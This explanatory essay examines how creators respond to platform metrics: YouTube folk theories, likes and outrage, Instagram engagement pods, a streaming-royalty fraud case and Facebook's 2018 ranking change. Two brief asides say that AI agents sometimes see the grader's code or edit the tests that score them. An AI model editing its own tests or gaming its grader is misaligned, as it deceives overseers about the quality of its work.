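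Many creators also fear that one unpopular video will damage the whole channel. Eschebach, Banovic and McDonald (2025) interviewed 12 American educational YouTubers for *Playing “Google’s Game”*, and six of them believed this. Two of the 12 had seen a video do worse than expected after they changed its narrator or visual style, but neither saw the lasting harm to the channel that they had feared.

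Individual creators cannot test some of their beliefs. Grace Victory, a mixed-race British vlogger, argued that YouTube's recommendations lead people from one white creator to another. Bishop cites other research suggesting that YouTube promotes white creators disproportionately, which gives the idea some support. But Victory could not know how many views a white vlogger would have got with the same video. Researchers with enough data could investigate this, but a creator whose income is at stake can only compare her own experience with other people's.

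A false theory can also lead a creator to good decisions. Astrid's room tours may do well because the ranking system favours beauty and lifestyle videos, or because more people want to watch a room tour than a book review. Making another room tour makes sense under either explanation, so she can follow the theory successfully for years without learning whether it is true.

### Why false beliefs survive

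One of Choi and colleagues' interviewees made similar videos, but one passed a million views while another did poorly. She concluded that only the algorithm could explain the difference. Luck could also explain it, such as whether an early viewer shared the video with a large group of friends.

When luck matters this much, creators need a very large number of videos to test a theory. Suppose a channel's views vary so widely that about one video in six gets more than 2.7 times the typical number. The creator wants to know whether publishing in the evening raises views by 20%, which would be valuable. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase by the usual statistical standard, the creator would need about 470 evening videos and 470 others. At two videos a week, the test would take about nine years.

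YouTube's thumbnail test avoids this problem because it compares versions of the same video, but creators can't use it to choose a schedule or a subject. To test those, they usually have to rely on a few videos. Another of the Korean YouTubers guessed that the algorithm would favour a light subject, an entertaining title and a thumbnail with her face on it. She combined all three in a video of herself eating, and it didn't get the views she had hoped for. She can't tell from that result which of the three ideas was wrong, or whether any was.

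Luck can also make the ranking system look inconsistent. The Korean creators spoke of being "blessed" by the algorithm when a video took off, and many then tried to repeat whatever they thought had caused the success. But a hit's success is usually partly luck, so an equally good follow-up will tend to get fewer views. To the creator, this looks as if the algorithm has stopped promoting their videos. Several of the Korean creators concluded that their channels were "dead" or "abandoned".

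Comparing results with other creators helps a creator rule out luck. If ten friends all lose half their views in the same week, it probably wasn't chance. But they still can't tell whether YouTube changed its algorithm or the school holidays ended. The algorithm also keeps changing, so by the time a creator has enough videos to compare, the views on the early ones may reflect an older version.

Some beliefs also discourage people from testing them. A creator who thinks a break would ruin the channel won't take one, and so never finds out that it would have been harmless. The belief about beauty videos may even have produced its own evidence. If women who want to succeed on YouTube start with beauty videos, many of the successful women there will be beauty vloggers, and newcomers will take this as proof that the algorithm favours beauty vloggers. Melanie based her conclusion partly on which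 women's videos did well.

These problems are worst when the reward is hidden and results are slow to arrive. (AI models that reason about how they are scored sometimes have the grader's code in front of them, as a later section describes.)

### Posting more when the likes come in

A person can respond to rewards without any theory about them, just as a rat presses a lever faster when pressing brings more food. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether people post on social media in the same way. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening.

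Their model describes how long someone waits before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without the likes that another post would bring. In a simple version of this trade-off, the cost of waiting for a time $\tau$ is

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\tau$$

where $C$ is how much the person minds the effort and $\bar{R}$ is the average rate of reward they have come to expect. The cost is lowest when $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$, so if the expected reward becomes four times as large, the best wait is half as long. After every post, the model compares the likes with what the person expected, then adjusts both the expectation and the wait.

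For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the expected reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter.

These figures alone don't prove that likes caused people to post sooner, because someone on holiday in a beautiful place may post more often and also get more likes per picture. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session, while the researchers controlled the likes. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. The effect was modest, but the likes clearly caused it.

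The model without learning was easy to beat because it assumed that each person always posts at the same average rate. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, comparing seven models on data from 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the reward. They fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model did.

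Reward learning was still part of the explanation. People tended to post again sooner after a post got more likes than usual, and simulated users without reward learning did not show this pattern. But the results may not apply as well to professional creators, who often publish on a schedule. The typical user in this study had fewer than 400 followers, and people who posted more often relied somewhat more on habit.

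Both models also treat every post as the same, so they can't show that likes affect what people say, only how often they post. An earlier study that Lindström and colleagues cite found that people whose posts got bad ratings went on to write worse ones, although learning theory would predict an improvement.

### Learning to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied the content of people's posts. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court in 2018. The rest, who were less interested in politics, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forced off an overbooked plane.

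When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed about 2% to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. This estimate accounts for how much the person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

An effect of 2% or 3% is small. Brady and colleagues suggest that it could add up over time and across a network, but their estimate covers only the next day. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. If so, the estimate misses most of the learning. Alternatively, the effect may level off.

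The researchers acknowledge that these data can't establish cause and effect. An argument that lasts several days could produce both a popular outraged tweet on Monday and more outrage on Tuesday. Their results held when they controlled for events that affected everyone on a given day, but this wouldn't account for an argument confined to one person's circle.

They therefore ran two experiments with 240 people in total. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose either an outraged tweet or a neutral one to post to a simulated network, trying to get as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. In the second, half of the participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those.

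Participants also learned by watching others. Before the first round, each person read 12 tweets from the network. When nine of the 12 expressed outrage, the odds were about five to one that the participant would start with an outraged tweet, before receiving any likes. These participants then changed their choices less in response to likes than people who had read only neutral tweets. In the Twitter data, people in more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, although outraged people may also have chosen to join such networks.

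The experiments are good evidence that likes can change what people post. They are weaker evidence that people learn what gets likes without a theory, because participants knew the goal was to get likes and had only two kinds of tweet to choose from. Many must have noticed which kind did better. Learning with a theory and learning without one are probably also hard to separate outside the laboratory. Astrid, for example, noticed that her room tours got more views, and she made more of them.

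People who express more outrage may feel it, so the increase isn't necessarily gaming. Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, and they raise the possibility that social media separates expressing outrage from feeling it. If people express more outrage than they feel because it gets likes, the likes have made their tweets less sincere, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

### Creators who hold back

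Creators don't always use what they have learned. One of the educational YouTubers, who ran an engineering channel with more than a million subscribers, tried a positive and a negative title on the same video. The negative one got "10 times the views". The creator made a living from videos but kept the channel positive, because they didn't want to promote negativity unnecessarily.

Ten of the 12 creators admitted to using clickbait, and ten said it frustrated them. One told Eschebach and colleagues that "you can't survive without some degree of playing the game". Most compromised by trying to use only the kinds of clickbait that their videos could support. For example, a thumbnail might show a surprising demonstration that was in the video, or a title might point to something viewers would learn by watching. Several also tied their videos to current trends, which let them attract viewers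 without misleading them.

These creators had professional standards to protect. Most wanted above all to share knowledge, and several were teachers or professors. Two had other people check their videos for accuracy, which would make little sense if they then put false claims in the thumbnails. They also worried about losing viewers' trust, since people who feel "lied to" may not come back.

Other income made it easier for creators to avoid clickbait. A computer science professor avoided it and had turned off advertising on their videos. A mathematics YouTuber who made a living from videos also avoided clickbait, but relied heavily on Patreon, where viewers pay creators directly. A misleading title can get a click from a stranger, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone to pay every month. So some creators who seem to resist YouTube's rewards may be responding to a different reward that is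 closer to what viewers value.

Choi and colleagues found some of the same motives among the Korean YouTubers. A creator of music playlists passed over trendy songs to express his own taste. A cosmetics reviewer considered switching to more popular subjects but feared losing her channel's "identity and color". Another creator had worried constantly about the algorithm when YouTube was his only source of income. He now earned most of his money from companies that hired him to make videos, and no longer minded if his own videos got few views.

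Other creators stopped trying to please the algorithm because it hadn't worked. One compared the algorithm to the stock market, which people can't stop watching even though it exhausts them. In *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, an ethnography of the YouTube industry, Glatt (2022) found that creators all saw the algorithm as a hostile force that made their work more stressful and less predictable. Someone who gives up from exhaustion might well start trying again if the rewards became easier to understand.

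Holding back isn't always good for viewers, either. One of the Korean creators stopped posting about LGBTQ subjects because he thought advertisers might not like them. Unlike the engineering YouTuber, who gave up views to avoid something harmful, he gave up something worthwhile to protect his income.

It is hard to say how common restraint is. Eschebach and colleagues contacted more than 200 educational YouTubers directly and acknowledge that those who agreed to take part may have cared more than most about sharing knowledge. The creators also described their own thumbnails, and people are likely to be generous in judging their own exaggerations. Independent raters could check this by comparing the thumbnails with the videos.

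Even if these creators are as careful as they say, viewers may not notice much difference. If negative titles often get ten times the views, most of what people see will come from creators willing to use them.

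## Engagement pods and bought streams: producing the numbers without the audience

A creator who doesn't want to rely on misleading titles can get likes by trading them with other creators. On Instagram, the groups that organize these trades are called engagement pods.

In early 2016, Instagram announced that it would start ordering people's feeds by what it believed they would care about most. Digiday reported that pods appeared because creators were scrambling to stay visible under the new ranking. Early pods had up to 30 members, the limit for an Instagram group chat at the time, who commented on each other's posts every day. Kantrowitz explained in BuzzFeed News that Instagram used likes and comments to decide whether to move a post up the feed or show it on the Explore page. A burst of comments from pod members could therefore put a post in front of strangers. *Following Their Footsteps*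 (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) named this kind of exchange "reciprocity abuse".

A like from a pod is hard to classify. A real person pressed the button, so the count is accurate, as it was for the bedroom Wimbledon video. But the people who clicked on that video wanted to see it, whereas pod members press the button because the pod's rules require it. Instagram treats a like as a sign of interest, and a pod member may have none. A pod like is therefore closer to falsifying the measurement than a misleading thumbnail is, though not as close as a like from a bot.

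### How large pods work

For *The Pod People* (2020), Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues began by searching Google for Instagram pods, as a curious creator would. The results led them to Telegram, a messaging app that allows much larger groups than Instagram does. Pods often advertised other pods, so finding one could lead to more. The researchers studied 432 pods and collected 1.8 million Instagram posts that members had advertised in them, from 111,455 accounts.

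Before asking for help, a member must like or comment on other members' posts, following the pod's rules about how many and in what way. The member can then share a link to a new post for others to like or comment on. A bot often checks that members have done this and may remove those who haven't. The median delay between publishing a post and advertising it in a pod is one minute.

The average pod had 918 members, but half had 156 or fewer and the largest had 17,301. The 25 largest pods accounted for 54% of the posts. Joining was easy, since only 4% of pods required a minimum number of followers, according to NYU Tandon's *Researchers use machine learning to unearth underground Instagram “pods”* (2020). The researchers probably missed many pods that were more selective or focused on special interests, so these figures describe the pods that were easiest to find.

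### How detectable pods are

Bots tend to like the same posts at almost the same time, and platforms look for that pattern. Pod members are harder to spot because they are real people who like posts by hand and also like other posts for ordinary reasons.

Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pod posts from other posts with similar numbers of likes and comments. For pods that exchanged both, the best version had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it would rate a random pod post as more suspicious than a random ordinary post 94% of the time. It caught 87% of pod posts and wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary ones.

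The comments were the main sign of pod activity. Pod members often wrote generic praise, using words such as "great" and "nice", while comments on ordinary posts were more conversational. Pod organizers thus had Instagram's problem on a smaller scale, because members could meet a quota of comments without being interested in the posts. Some pods required comments to relate to the caption or reach a minimum length, and the researchers found such pods when they examined the classifier's mistakes.

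As with the detector for misleading thumbnails, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if few posts had been in a pod. If 20 of every 1,000 posts had been, the classifier would catch about 17 and wrongly flag about 137 others. The researchers told NYU Tandon that commercial use would require much better accuracy, but that platforms could achieve it with the richer data they hold.

### Do pods win a real audience?

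Pods deliver likes. When BuzzFeed News set up a test account called ViralHippo and joined a pod, a post it shared there quickly began to receive them. It is harder to tell whether anyone outside the pod then takes an interest.

Weerasinghe and colleagues compared the comments people got before they first used a pod with the comments on later posts that the classifier judged not to have been in a pod. Of the 517 people with enough data, 70% got at least twice as many comments, and the average increase among that 70% was fivefold. People who put a larger share of their posts in pods saw larger increases.

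This suggests that pods help creators find a real audience, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not run a randomized experiment. Someone who joined a pod may also have started taking better photographs or posting at better times, and might have gained followers without the pod.

The classifier's mistakes could also inflate the result. Suppose someone always gets ten real comments per post, and a pod adds 50 more. After joining, this person publishes 100 posts and puts 90 of them in the pod. If the classifier misses one pod post in ten, it mixes nine pod posts with 60 comments each in with the ten ordinary posts. Those 19 posts average about 34 comments, more than three times the true figure, even though the real audience hasn't grown. This error would affect heavy pod users most, so it could produce part of the link between pod use and growth. The researchers gave less weight to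 posts the classifier was unsure about, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Volunteers could settle the question by tossing a coin to decide which of their posts to put in a pod, though using a pod would break Instagram's rules.

### Workers' resistance or cheating?

Some researchers who study pods object to treating them mainly as abuse. In *Weapons of the Chic*, O'Meara (2019) describes them as grassroots communities and a form of resistance to the working conditions platforms have created. O'Meara's later dissertation, *Influencer Engagement Pods and the Struggle Over Measure in Instagram Platform Labour*, compares pods to older conflicts between workers and employers over how to measure work. Bonini, Treré and Murtula spent several months inside pods and also emphasize solidarity in *Resistenza e solidarietà algoritmica nelle piattaforme digitali*.

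In *Playing the visibility game*, Cotter (2019) makes a related argument about influencers' tactics in general. Cotter read influencers' discussions in closed Facebook groups, blogs and videos between September 2017 and January 2018. Some thought influence came from building relationships with followers, while others were willing to simulate those relationships. Cotter describes both groups as "playing the visibility game", because talk of "gaming the system" blames users, lets the platform appear neutral and gives it an excuse to keep its algorithm secret.

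Cotter is right that Instagram shares responsibility, since it chose to reward comments and left creators to guess how much comments mattered. But when a pod moves one post up the feed, other posts move down, and the people who made those may be just as poorly paid. Pods can also hurt sponsors. The YouTuber Zach Bussey told Digiday that a brand working with a pod member may get the wrong numbers.

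Solidarity also describes some pods better than others. Thirty people who comment on each other's work every day may well become a community. In the Telegram pods, half of the users averaged three or fewer messages per pod they joined, which looks more like trying out a service. Message counts don't measure what pods meant to the people who stayed, though, and the months Bonini and colleagues spent inside pods are better evidence of that.

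### Songs streamed by bots

Pod members have to give likes to get them, but someone who controls enough accounts doesn't need other people's help. On a music service, the streams those accounts generate earn money directly.

Streaming services typically put a percentage of their revenue into royalty pools and divide these according to each song's share of all streams. If a pool contains $1 million for 200 million streams, each stream earns half a cent. Adding 10 million fake streams lowers that to about 0.48 cents. The fraudster collects about $47,600, all of it out of other people's royalties. A musician with a million real streams gets $4,762 instead of $5,000 and would have trouble working out why.

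The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) describes how a musician in North Carolina exploited this system from 2017 to 2024. Smith set up thousands of accounts under false names and used software to make them play songs he owned. In October 2017, he calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play 636 songs a day, which would bring in about $1.2 million a year at half a cent per stream. Each account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription cost.

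The main difficulty was that too many streams of one song would attract attention. In December 2018, Smith told two associates that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. He couldn't write that many himself, so he had begun buying them from the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands. By June 2019, the scheme was making about $110,000 a month.

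Smith could not change the services' counters, so he had to supply listeners that looked real. Some AI agents, by contrast, can edit the tests that score them, as a later section describes. The services had made fraud harder by looking for suspicious songs, so he spread his fake streams across more songs, which AI-generated music made affordable.

The official figures for Smith's earnings differ. The indictment alleged more than $10 million in royalties and quoted a 2024 email in which he boasted of $12 million. His plea agreement required him to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to WWAY's *North Carolina Man admits guilt in AI-driven music streaming fraud scheme*. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months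 In Prison* (2026).

### Changing the payment rules

US regulations already made manipulated streams ineligible for one kind of songwriter royalty, and the streaming services' terms banned bots, but it was hard to tell which streams were fake. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the services and the distributors that deliver music to them now use technical checks and verify their customers' identities.

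In 2024, Spotify also stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, and began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant levels of artificial streaming. The charges give distributors a reason to turn away suspicious customers.

The threshold makes it harder to profit from spreading fake streams thinly across many songs. Smith claimed 4 billion streams over about five years. If he had divided them evenly among 400,000 songs and four services, each song would have had 500 streams a year on each service, too few to earn anything under Spotify's rule. He could have used half as many songs, but each would have had twice as many streams and been easier to detect. The rule therefore works best together with good detection. It also takes money from honest musicians with very small audiences.

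### What holds other creators back

Many creators apparently don't join pods or run schemes like Smith's, even though joining a pod takes minutes and his scheme ran for years. Cost, detection, bans, the law and conscience could all help explain this, but the evidence for each is uneven.

Pods take time, since members have to engage with other people's posts before they can promote their own. This may be why half of the users in Weerasinghe and colleagues' data posted so little in each pod, though the researchers didn't ask them. Smith could afford to put $1.3 million into accounts between 2020 and 2023 because the money came from royalties he had already collected. Starting is probably harder than continuing, because a beginner has to pay for accounts and songs before the first royalties arrive.

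Detection on its own did little to stop Smith either. A distributor warned him about a suspicious song in March 2018. That October, it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his music. One of the largest services reached the same conclusion in 2019. Smith denied everything and continued the scheme with other distributors. The organization that collects one type of songwriter royalty did not halt his payments until 2023. Detection may well discourage less determined people, who don't appear in court records.

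Bans have a similar weakness. In 2018, Facebook, which owns Instagram, removed ten groups that Instagram confirmed had broken its terms. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that pods on Facebook were smaller and didn't last long, so enforcement there apparently had some effect. But Instagram couldn't remove groups from Telegram, where new pods were appearing at an increasing rate. Banning members' Instagram accounts might deter them more, since a creator could lose years of work, but these studies didn't measure that.

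Before 2024, musicians had little reason to fear prosecution for streaming fraud, so the law can't explain why most of them avoided it. Smith's was the first US conviction for this kind of fraud, Cooke reports, although Denmark had already prosecuted someone. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encouraged people to try it. The group had reason to stress this point because it was arguing for a prison sentence, but the lack of earlier US convictions supports it. Smith was sentenced to 18 months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. It is too early to know whether his sentence will deter others. Pod members have much less reason to worry, because Smith's crime involved lying to obtain royalties.

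That leaves conscience, which is the hardest to measure. Many of the influencers Cotter observed valued authenticity, and someone who believes influence comes from real relationships has a reason to avoid pods. But authenticity also helps influencers attract followers and sponsors, so valuing it may be partly self-interest. Smith told the judge he was deeply sorry, but he was awaiting sentence and had reason to say so whether or not he meant it.

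Many creators stay out of pods, even though pods are easy to join and hard to detect. Conscience may be the reason, but some creators may never have heard of pods, and others may doubt that they work or fear that followers would find out. Researchers have mostly studied the people who joined. To learn why others didn't, they would need to survey creators who knew about pods and had the chance to join, preferably anonymously, because few people would admit that only the fear of getting caught had stopped them.

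## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the publishers who objected to it

Instagram pods traded comments because Instagram's ranking system counted them. In January 2018, Facebook, which owned Instagram, made comments count for much more in ranking its own News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook. Publishers and political parties soon noticed which posts did well. Some told Facebook it was rewarding the wrong kinds of posts, and some of the parties that complained said they were publishing such posts anyway.

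### What Facebook wanted and what it counted

Facebook said it wanted to bring friends and family closer together. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, such as a friend asking for advice or a news article that people wanted to discuss. Publishers and businesses would reach fewer people, especially if their posts rarely drew comments. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

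Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. But Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

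Facebook measured its success with a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported the weights for the first half of 2018 from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

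Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies, but the same ones for likes, reactions, reshares and comments. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so "You should be ashamed of yourselves" would qualify and "Congratulations!" would not. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

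The team had little more than a month to choose these weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. To predict how many more posts people would write if they got more feedback, it also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, not only what they found meaningful. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could earn 30 points.

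### Scoring two posts

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a guide to the new bus timetable and an opinion piece claiming that people who drive to work are ruining the town. The interaction counts below are invented.

| | Bus guide | Attack on drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 400 | 100 |
| Reaction emojis | 20 | 120 |
| Reshares without text | 10 | 40 |
| Significant comments | 10 | 90 |
| Significant reshares | 5 | 20 |
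| Total interactions | 445 | 370 |
| Total points | 1,000 | 4,200 |

The attack gets fewer interactions than the bus guide but more than four times as many points. Most of its points come from the 90 comments, and an insulting comment counts as much as a thankful one. The attack would still outscore the guide after the adjustment for closeness, by 1,260 to 1,000, even if all its interactions came from strangers and all the guide's counted in full.

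The real feed ranked posts by predicted interactions and used many other signals, so this calculation shows only which way the weights pushed.

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. People also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

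### BuzzFeed's complaint

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed was struggling to find an audience for its articles on animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that Facebook's ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also thought the ranking favoured junk science, disturbing news and gross images.

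Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses. But his account was specific enough for Facebook to check, and its researchers found some support for it. In November 2018, one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. Facebook's ranking may not be the cause of this correlation, since an upsetting story may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking system. The researcher nevertheless expected some publishers to exploit the pattern "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

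The email is good evidence that BuzzFeed felt pressure to publish divisive posts. It doesn't show how far BuzzFeed gave in to it.

### What the parties said and what outsiders found

Facebook researchers heard similar complaints when they visited European political parties. In an internal report of April 2019, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

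The leaked report shows that parties made these claims to Facebook. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that runs negative campaigns has an obvious reason to blame someone else for them.

A Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) included an outside analysis by Sotrender, a social media analytics firm, which found that negative posts by major Polish parties were more likely to be shared widely after 2018. Before then, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. This is consistent with the complaint that the ranking change rewarded negativity, but the parties did not clearly become more negative in response. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Sotrender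 looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere.

In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, according to a security firm that Hagey and Horwitz cite. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, so the conflict could explain much of the rise.

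In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied more than a thousand local party pages in the United States. Near the end of 2018, interactions with Republican posts rose sharply compared with Democratic ones. This happened only on Facebook, so a general surge of Republican enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. The researchers think the ranking change may have been responsible, but they had no access to the algorithm. Their result also doesn't show that either party's posts became more negative.

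*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), which covers news posts on Facebook in six countries, is the clearest evidence against a general reward for negativity. Negative posts got fewer reactions and comments than others, especially when they were about politics, and about as many shares. This seriously weakens the claim that negativity always increases engagement on Facebook. It weakens Peretti's claim less, because a report of a fatal flood is negative without starting an argument, while a joke about white people can start one without being negative. The study also compares different kinds of news post, not the same publishers before and after the 2018 change.

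Facebook's public defence mostly addressed the broader accusation that it had polarized society. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, Facebook argued that a change to one platform's ranking could not explain this polarization, which in the United States began decades before social media. That is a reasonable argument about polarization, but a ranking change could still have given publishers and political parties a reason to post worse content.

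### Why parties didn't stop

The political parties' complaints are unusual because they came from the people responding to the reward. The parties saw what was wrong with it and told Facebook, which had set it, but said they couldn't ignore it. Spanish parties described themselves as "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning".

Suppose two parties compete for 100,000 views. If both post about policy, they get 50,000 each. If only one attacks the other, the attacker gets 70,000 and its rival 30,000. If both attack, they get 50,000 each. Attacking gains a party 20,000 views whatever its rival does, so both attack, even though neither gets more views than if both had posted about policy. Each could still sincerely prefer a ranking system that didn't reward attacks.

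The parties could agree to stop attacking, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, perhaps through pages not officially connected to the party. Facebook could change the reward for everyone at once, so it made sense for the parties to complain to Facebook while continuing to attack.

Some educational YouTubers could hold back on clickbait without serious harm, but a political party that loses reach before an election may lose seats to a less scrupulous rival.

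Poland's far-right Confederation party was less reluctant. Its social media head called Facebook's software a "hate algorithm" but said the party was "good with emotional messages". Razem, a left-wing opponent, tried short videos and posting in groups, but found that its posts seldom reached beyond its existing supporters unless the posts attacked someone.

The evidence for this explanation is mainly what the parties said about themselves. Some might have attacked their opponents just as often under the old ranking, as Civic Platform's change in 2015 suggests. A stronger test would compare parties that faced aggressive rivals on Facebook with similar parties that didn't, before and after January 2018.

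### Changing the weights

Facebook employees had foreseen part of the problem. One had asked whether making reactions worth five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of another Washington Post investigation. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

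Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero by 1 October 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. If that is right, counting angry reactions had shown users more of this content without making them more active. But Facebook had also planned to change the weights of other reactions and stop counting deleted and single-character comments at about the same time, so outsiders can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the change to the angry reaction.

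The patch would have made little difference to the post attacking drivers. If 100 of its 120 reactions had been angry, the post would have lost 500 points and kept 3,700, because most of its score came from comments. People who click the angry emoji may also be angry enough to write a five-word comment.

Another patch dealt with reshares. The ranking software gave posts extra credit for "downstream MSI", a prediction of whether people would comment on them or share them further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts slowed the spread of false information, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

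Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing the credit more widely. According to her notes from April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the metric that had caused the problem, so a fix could be rejected for lowering it.

The patch covered only certain subjects, so it relied on a classifier to recognise political posts, and any that the classifier missed kept their extra credit. A leaked Facebook planning document proposed removing the downstream share prediction from all posts, because the classifier missed much political content in many of the countries the company considered at risk.

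Facebook also had trouble demoting individual posts. It could halve the score of a post its software flagged as harmful. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of someone's feed.

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. It then reduced the visibility of news and political content more generally, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes, before ending that policy in January 2025. Showing less political content reduces the reward for political attacks, but it also reduces the reach of careful reporting.

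The reported benefits of these patches concern what users saw and don't show whether publishers and parties changed what they posted. A year after Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, the Confederation party said it hadn't noticed much effect.

### Predicting the response before launch

A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested three versions of the points system on some of its users before launch. Such a test can show how users react to a new selection of existing posts, but it is a poor way to learn how publishers will adapt. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that a platform can't easily divide creators into separate groups with different rewards, and that creators take time to change what they make.

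They propose simulating the creators instead, and mention BuzzFeed and the Polish parties as examples of what such a simulation might catch. In their "exposure game", the recommendation system represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, called a vector. The better an item's vector $s_i$ matches a user's vector $c$, the higher its score $\langle c, s_i \rangle$. The probability that the user sees item $i$ is

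$$p_i(c) = \frac{e^{\langle c, s_i \rangle/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle c, s_j \rangle/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all competing items. The number $\tau$ controls how much exposure goes to items that don't have the top score, for instance because the platform is exploring what else a user might like. Suppose two items score 0.9 and 0.6 for the same user. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the better match gets about 95% of the exposure. When $\tau$ is 1, it gets only 57%.

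Each simulated creator chooses a vector to win as much exposure as possible, given what the others have chosen. The researchers then search for a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The parties in the earlier example reach a Nash equilibrium when both attack. The items in the creators' equilibrium indicate what the algorithm encourages them to make.

Hron and colleagues' main finding, in theory and in simulations using film data from MovieLens and music data from LastFM, is that the amount of exploration strongly affects what creators make. With little exploration, a slightly better match gets nearly all of a user's attention, so creators specialize in particular groups. They do better by making something with broad appeal when there is a lot of exploration. The number of dimensions in the vectors also affected how far creators targeted groups of users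 by gender.

In their model, Hron and colleagues assume that creators know exactly how the system will represent their work and what every user likes. They consider the first assumption the least realistic, but argue that successful creators can partly learn how the system represents their work by trial and error. Some games also have no equilibrium in which each creator settles on a single item, so creators might keep changing what they make indefinitely.

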